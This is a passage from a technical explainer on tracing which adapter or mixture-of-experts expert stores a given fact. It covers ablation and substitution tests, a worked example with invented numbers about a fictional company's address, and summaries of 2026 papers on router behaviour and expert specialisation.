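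An engineer can limit the problem by training the router on public or invented examples and adding the protected adapters to the library afterwards. The router will probably select those adapters less accurately, as the encoder's 11-point difference suggests, but a later deletion won't require retraining it. Another option is AdapterSwap's selection method, which uses samples from the protected partitions but lets the operator discard the old LDA directions and clusters and calculate new ones without the deleted text.

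If Pellworth withdraws its notices, it is harder to remove their content from other adapters. The engineer can use the training records to find any contracts that repeat the notices. Jointly trained adapters have no such records, so the engineer may have to retrain the whole set.

The base model may also still produce the address because it learned it from public sources. A data owner who wants a private file removed may not object to the model repeating information from a public website. An engineer correcting an outdated address will usually find it easier to add an adapter with the new address, and make sure the router selects it, than to remove every source of the old one.

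## Testing which adapter holds a fact

To find out which adapter supplied a fact, an engineer has to change the system and measure the effect on the answer. Training records show only which text went into each adapter, and a routing log shows only which adapters acted on an answer. The test described here combines checks that researchers have used separately, some on adapters and some on the experts of MoE models.

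### Before changing anything

The engineer first switches off every adapter and records the probability the base model gives to the correct answer, which shows how much the adapters have to add. The written answer alone doesn't show this. A base model that writes "Bristol" may still give the correct answer, "Leeds", a probability of 0.4, and then almost any adapter could change the output to "Leeds". The engineer also checks that the complete system gives the right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to trace.

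Next, the engineer logs the routing for both the question and answer tokens. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) gave an MoE model pairs of related questions and compared the experts that each question used. Within each pair, expert usage was nearly identical while the model processed the questions. For some pairs, usage then diverged sharply as the model generated its answers, so a log of the question tokens alone could have missed the difference.

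The engineer can skip testing any adapter whose weight is zero throughout the log. A plain softmax gives every adapter some weight, so the engineer can't rule out any of them this way.

### Running adapters alone and removing them

The engineer runs each remaining adapter alone at full strength to see whether it can produce the answer by itself. If the router gave that adapter only a quarter of its strength, the engineer runs it again at the logged weights to see whether it could have produced the answer in practice.

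To test necessity, the engineer removes each adapter twice, once with the router's weights fixed and once with the router free to choose again. With fixed weights, the other adapters keep their logged weights gᵢ. If j is the removed adapter, the layer computes

output = Wx + Σᵢ gᵢBᵢAᵢx − gⱼBⱼAⱼx

Each logged weight belongs to a particular token, so the text must also stay the same. The engineer can supply the start of the answer, "Pellworth's head office is in", and measure the probability that "Leeds" comes next.

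Removing an adapter while holding the other routing weights fixed measures what it contributed to the original answer, while letting the router recompute the weights shows what users would see if someone deleted the adapter. The results can differ because the router may rescale the remaining weights, and because routers in later layers respond to the changed vector x.

Rescaling alone can have a large effect. Chen and Yao (2026) showed this in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model whose router picks eight of 256 experts for each token and rescales their weights to add up to one. Using only the top four experts, with their weights again rescaled to add up to one, lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 4.65 percentage points. Chen and Yao then kept the same four experts but scaled their weights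 as if the router had selected 16, which reduced the experts' effect on the output. The loss shrank to 0.35 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The original loss had therefore come mostly from giving the remaining experts too much weight rather than from removing the other four.

If no single removal changes the answer, the engineer has to remove adapters in pairs. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with adapters that produced the fact when run alone.

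### Wrong adapters, new wordings and control facts

If the system stops answering correctly when the engineer removes an adapter, that adapter may have held either the fact or a general skill needed to answer at all. To find out which, the engineer replaces it with an adapter trained the same way on different documents and keeps the routing weights the same. If the correct answer returns, the original adapter was probably supplying a skill.

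Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, ran such a test with adapters trained to reproduce, without a document, the answers that the base model gives when it can read the document. In one version, they trained a single adapter on one document after another and saved a copy after each. They asked questions about each document using the copy saved after the next one. On NarrativeQA, with a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion parameters, the word-overlap score fell from 26.52 with the copy saved just after that document to 6.56 with the next copy. The base model scored 12.26 without an adapter, so training on one more document had removed the benefit of training on the earlier one.

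This result concerns forgetting in an adapter that keeps changing. Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate adapter for each document, but they did not apply the swap to those adapters. Doing so would have tested more directly which document each adapter held.

A wrong adapter can also make a model less accurate. When Zheng and colleagues always switched on the document adapter that best matched a question, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on common-sense questions, which needed no document, fell from 85.18 to 72.40 per cent. An engineer who compares only the right adapter with a wrong one could therefore mistake this damage for evidence that the right adapter stores the fact. Both should also be compared with the base model, and only the right adapter should improve on it.

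The engineer then repeats the test with rephrased questions and with control facts. Removing the notices adapter should also remove other facts that appear only in the notices, but it should not affect facts from the contracts or facts already stored in the base model. Small changes mean little if the model samples its words at random. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reports that about 2 per cent of answers changed between identical runs.

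### A worked example

Suppose Pellworth's system has four frozen adapters and a learned soft router. The base model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.02, and the complete system gives it 0.91. The engineer tests each adapter and gets these invented results:

| Adapter | Average router weight | Probability of "Leeds", adapter alone | Adapter removed, weights fixed | Adapter removed, router free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
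| Contracts | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Notices | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Handbook | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Supplier directory | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The contracts adapter contributes little to the answer, although someone who read only the log would credit it because it has more than half the weight. On its own, it does hardly better than the base model, and removing it barely changes the answer. If the router can reassign the weights after the removal, the answer even improves slightly, because the weight of the notices adapter rises from 0.25 to 0.56.

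The notices adapter supplied the address in the original answer. It can produce the address alone, and removing it while the other weights stay fixed lowers the address's probability to 0.08. But when the router is allowed to recompute the weights, the probability recovers to 0.72. In the new log, the handbook adapter's weight has risen from 0.15 to 0.48. Rescaling alone would raise it only to 0.20, so the rest of the increase must come from routers in later layers.

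The handbook adapter is also sufficient, so the engineer removes both. The probability falls to 0.02, the same as for the base model. The engineer then searches the training records and finds the address in the handbook's instructions for new staff. The engineer can cite the notices to explain the original answer, but has to change both adapters to correct the address.

Two checks support this reading. When the engineer replaces the notices adapter with one trained on another company's notices, again with the weights fixed, the probability is 0.06, so a general skill learned from company notices does not explain the result. Removing the notices adapter also does not change the answer to a question about payment terms, because that answer is in the contracts.

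With four adapters, this test takes 16 runs for each question: two to set up, four with a single adapter active, eight removals, one pair and one substitution. Testing twelve wordings and twelve control questions therefore takes 384 short runs. With 1,000 adapters, the test is practical only if the router selects a few of them for each answer.

The same test could supply the missing comparison between learned and untrained routers. A researcher could keep the adapters and facts fixed, change only the router, and count how many facts depend on a single adapter under each router.

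### How badly routing statistics predict removal

The misleading log in the Pellworth example is invented, but it matches what Engmann and colleagues found for router weights in real MoE models. They also examined four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to prune: how often the router selects an expert, its average weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary.

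The test compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked active experts on each statistic at five layers of three models, making 60 combinations. Removing the higher-ranked expert did not reliably do more damage than removing the lower-ranked one in any of them. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Small effects may therefore exist, but they would be of little use for identifying the expert responsible for a single answer.

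Redundancy explains much of this. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, which means the correct next token kept at least 92 per cent of its probability on a geometric average. Removing experts did more damage in the last layer, where removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431, leaving the correct token about 65 per cent of its probability.

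An average can hide the loss of a fact, however. If the loss on one token in 100 rose by 8 nats and the loss on the others stayed the same, the average loss would rise by only 0.08 nats. Yet that one token, which might be the name of a city, would be about 3,000 times less likely. Engmann and colleagues did not test facts separately. They also removed full experts from highly redundant models, whereas a fact that a company adds through one adapter may be stored nowhere else.

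The size of an expert's output was no better a guide. In OLMoE, removing one expert changed the layer's output 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. One of the other models showed a similar increase, but its router weights still did not predict which expert mattered.

### Finding the experts behind a fact

Comparing successes with failures can make routing logs more useful. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* does this by asking the same question in 12 to 42 languages. A model might name the species associated with the first stone tools correctly in English but incorrectly in Bengali. The method looks for experts that get more weight in the languages where the answer is right.

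Many such experts have nothing to do with the fact, so the method filters them out. It excludes about 5 per cent of experts that are prominent across many questions, as well as the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the form of the language. It also subtracts each expert's average weight in each language. A statistical test and a minimum difference in weight then leave at most 25 experts per question. The experiment uses two models with about 6,000 experts each.

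To check the result, the researchers switched off the selected experts, let the router choose replacements, and asked the questions again. They also switched off experts selected for a different question, the MoE version of substituting a wrong adapter. The figures below are the percentages of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
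| Selected for this question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Selected for another question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Chosen at random | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The method removed an average of 20 experts per question from the first model and 17 from the second. The large gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the selected experts matter for particular questions and not just for answering questions in general. This result doesn't contradict Engmann and colleagues, who ranked experts by general statistics and removed one at a time. Comparing logs of right and wrong answers to the same question is more informative than using general statistics, and removing a group leaves fewer experts that can compensate.

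Still, the model gave more than half of its correct answers as before. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. The method also needs facts that the model recalls inconsistently across languages. It worked less well when the model was already right in more than 80 per cent of languages, perhaps because robust facts are stored in more places. Increasing the selected experts' weights did not help the model answer in other languages, so these experts can be necessary without being sufficient.

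Pellworth's engineer could make the same comparison by asking for the address in many wordings and finding which adapters get more weight when the answer is right. Rewording a question in one language gives a weaker signal than translating it, though. With 11 English versions of each question, switching off the selected experts removed 34.5 per cent of GLM-4.5-Air's correct answers, compared with 50.1 per cent with translations into 31 languages. The comparison is best used to decide which adapters to test first.

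*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* starts from neurons instead. For each neuron in an expert, it calculates

importance = log p(answer with the neuron's weighted output added) − log p(answer without it)

For each type of fact, such as the capitals of countries, it ranks experts by how many of the 100 most important neurons they contain. It then blocks the top experts and measures the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer. An answer that the model ranks first scores 1, one that it ranks second scores 0.5, and so on.

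| Type of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE, none blocked | Qwen1.5-MoE, top ten blocked | OLMoE, none blocked | OLMoE, top ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Country and language | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Person and birthplace | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Blocking only the top expert usually had little effect. In Qwen1.5-MoE, blocking five experts lowered the score for capitals from 0.71 to 0.68, and blocking ten lowered it to 0.40. The paper's summary describes a 76 per cent drop for OLMoE on geographic facts, but the score for capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24 per cent.

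These experts serve a whole type of fact. One expert in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE ranks among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces, so it may help the model recognise a country or a person without storing the answer. The main results also lack a comparison with blocking ten randomly chosen experts, so they don't show how much of the damage is specific to these experts.

Another test in the same paper shows that components can depend on one another. Qwen1.5-MoE has shared experts that process every token, plus four that the router selects. The correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions 3 per cent of the time with only the shared experts active, never with only the top routed expert, and 82 per cent of the time with both. Adapters are easier to test in isolation, because the base model's feedforward layers keep working when an engineer switches off every adapter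 but one.

### Whether experts specialise

These experiments stem from a disagreement about whether a learned router divides knowledge in a way that people can follow. Wang and colleagues argue that the router's choices mainly reflect the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A linear router gives the vectors x and x′ scores that differ by W_r(x − x′), so tokens with similar vectors must get similar experts. But two very different tokens can also get the same experts, because the router ignores many directions in which vectors can differ. Shared experts are therefore poor evidence that two pieces of text concern the same subject.

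They also explain how a load-balancing loss can work against specialisation. Suppose every token vector in a batch is a common part μ plus its own part ξ. An expert whose row in the router matrix is w then gets the score

w · μ + w · ξ

If w · μ differs between experts, the router is biased towards the same few experts for every token in the batch. The balancing loss is lowest when w · μ is equal for all experts. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so μ then no longer affects the choice of expert. In a batch of Pellworth documents, μ would include whatever marks the text as about Pellworth, so training would stop the router from using the signal that could have kept the company's facts together.

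The proof assumes small scores, and in real training the balancing loss competes with the prediction loss. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the router of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the common direction in its deeper layers. They did not find this in two models trained without a balancing loss.

Their other results show that a log may contain little information about subject matter. They took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, and ran them through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same model. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts until the model began to write.

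In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain the same difficulty differently. They think experts do specialise, but each in several unrelated things. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a few active features out of many thousands. Most of these features are easier to describe than single neurons. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when it would be selected and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had one subject, all 20 should fall into one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. One expert responded to both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices.

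A possible reason is that subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. This affects the choice of control facts, because an engineer who removes a jointly trained adapter and then tests only other facts about Pellworth may miss damage to unrelated facts.

Using these features, Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe when the router selects each expert. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the expert's selection in new text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, while always predicting "selected" would score 0.26. So routing is partly predictable when a description can cover several subjects, but the scores don't measure what an expert contributes once selected.

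There is also clear evidence that routing separates broad kinds of text. Chen and Yao compared the 64 experts in each layer that their 35-billion-parameter model used most for Wikipedia text with the 64 it used most for program code. The two sets overlapped by 16.4 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected by chance. Keeping the 128 experts most used for code preserved 81.3 per cent of the routing weight on code, while keeping the 128 most used for Wikipedia preserved only 38.0 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of text grew with depth.

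These findings are compatible. Code and encyclopaedia articles produce very different internal vectors, so a geometric router separates them, as Wang and colleagues also observe. Pellworth's notices and contracts are far more alike. Even if a router sends code and prose to different experts, we have no reason to expect it to keep one company's documents apart, let alone one address.

### Designs that make a learned router easier to trace

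Routing depends partly on how much text the router has to balance at once. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MoE Routing Testbed*, using small models trained on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. They defined routing purity as the largest share of an expert's tokens from a single language, averaged over the experts. When training balanced the load within each single-language sequence, the experts could be pure or evenly used, but not both. Balancing over as many as 64 sequences greatly reduced this conflict. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less.

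A model with 9.6 billion parameters also predicted text better when it balanced over more sequences. Falke and colleagues could not measure purity in this model because its ordinary training text had no such clear divisions.

Falke and colleagues also built a reference router that assigned about half of the tokens by language, choosing those that most clearly belonged to one language. The model learned where to send the rest, which included digits, punctuation and many names. This router predicted text better than every fully learned router they tried, while assigning all the tokens by language gave the worst result. An engineer training adapters jointly could similarly send text with clear ownership to a fixed adapter and leave only general text to the router. Languages with different scripts are unusually easy to separate, so company documents would be a harder test.

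Making each expert very small can also help. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) used 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, like a rank-1 adapter with a nonlinear step in between. The router compares directions in a small space where every expert has a fixed position. Multiplying an expert's output direction by the model's final matrix shows which words the expert makes more likely. For one expert in layer 5, these included London, Paris, Berlin and Rome.

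Blocking single experts confirmed some of these labels. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2 per cent on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, since the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that only about 15 per cent of experts had one clear meaning, and 65 per cent mixed several. The models had at most 84 million parameters. An expert that makes the names of capitals more likely does not necessarily store which capital belongs to which country.

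An ordinary linear router allowed similar control over the output. The geometric design mainly made the right expert easier to find, because an expert's position indicates what it responds to.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, let each expert read the whole input but change only its own part of the output vector, so two experts in the same layer cannot overwrite each other. They tested this design on an artificial task in which one of 32 hidden causes produces each example. Their design and a standard MoE predicted equally well, and in both, the router's choices carried about 3 nats of information about the cause, out of a possible 3.47. But when they blanked out one part of the output vector, the damage was confined to fewer causes in their design.

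That is a useful warning against inferring where a fact is stored from how inputs are routed. However, in the standard MoE, Mankash and colleagues blanked out parts of the combined output, to which every expert contributes. They did not remove whole experts, as an engineer tracing a fact would, and whole experts might have been more specific than those parts.

In language models, their design also made single output values easier to describe. Written descriptions of each value scored 0.523 for how specifically they fitted it, compared with 0.268 for a standard MoE. Prediction loss was higher, at 2.417 against 2.22 for the standard MoE, although the standard MoE also had about a third more parameters. The separation lasts only until later layers mix the values again. Mankash and colleagues trained whole models this way, so nobody yet knows whether adapters restricted to separate outputs would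 work on an already trained base model.

An engineer who wants a learned router for stored facts can avoid most of these difficulties by training the adapters separately. Zheng and colleagues trained their document adapters this way. An embedding search finds a few candidate adapters. A small trained network then scores each one using its similarity to the question and the model's internal state and uncertainty as the model begins to answer. The system applies one adapter to the whole answer. With three candidates, the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 23.57 on NarrativeQA, compared with 30.22 when it always had the correct adapter and 12.26 with no adapter.

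The system can also fall back on the base model when the first word of its answer is too uncertain with the adapter active. In the common-sense test, this raised the larger model's accuracy from 72.40 to 79.44 per cent, still below the 85.18 it reached without adapters. Each answer has at most one adapter to test, which makes tracing easier. If the router's choice is kept fixed, removing that adapter leaves the base model to answer. Letting the router choose again after the removal shows whether another document contains the same fact.
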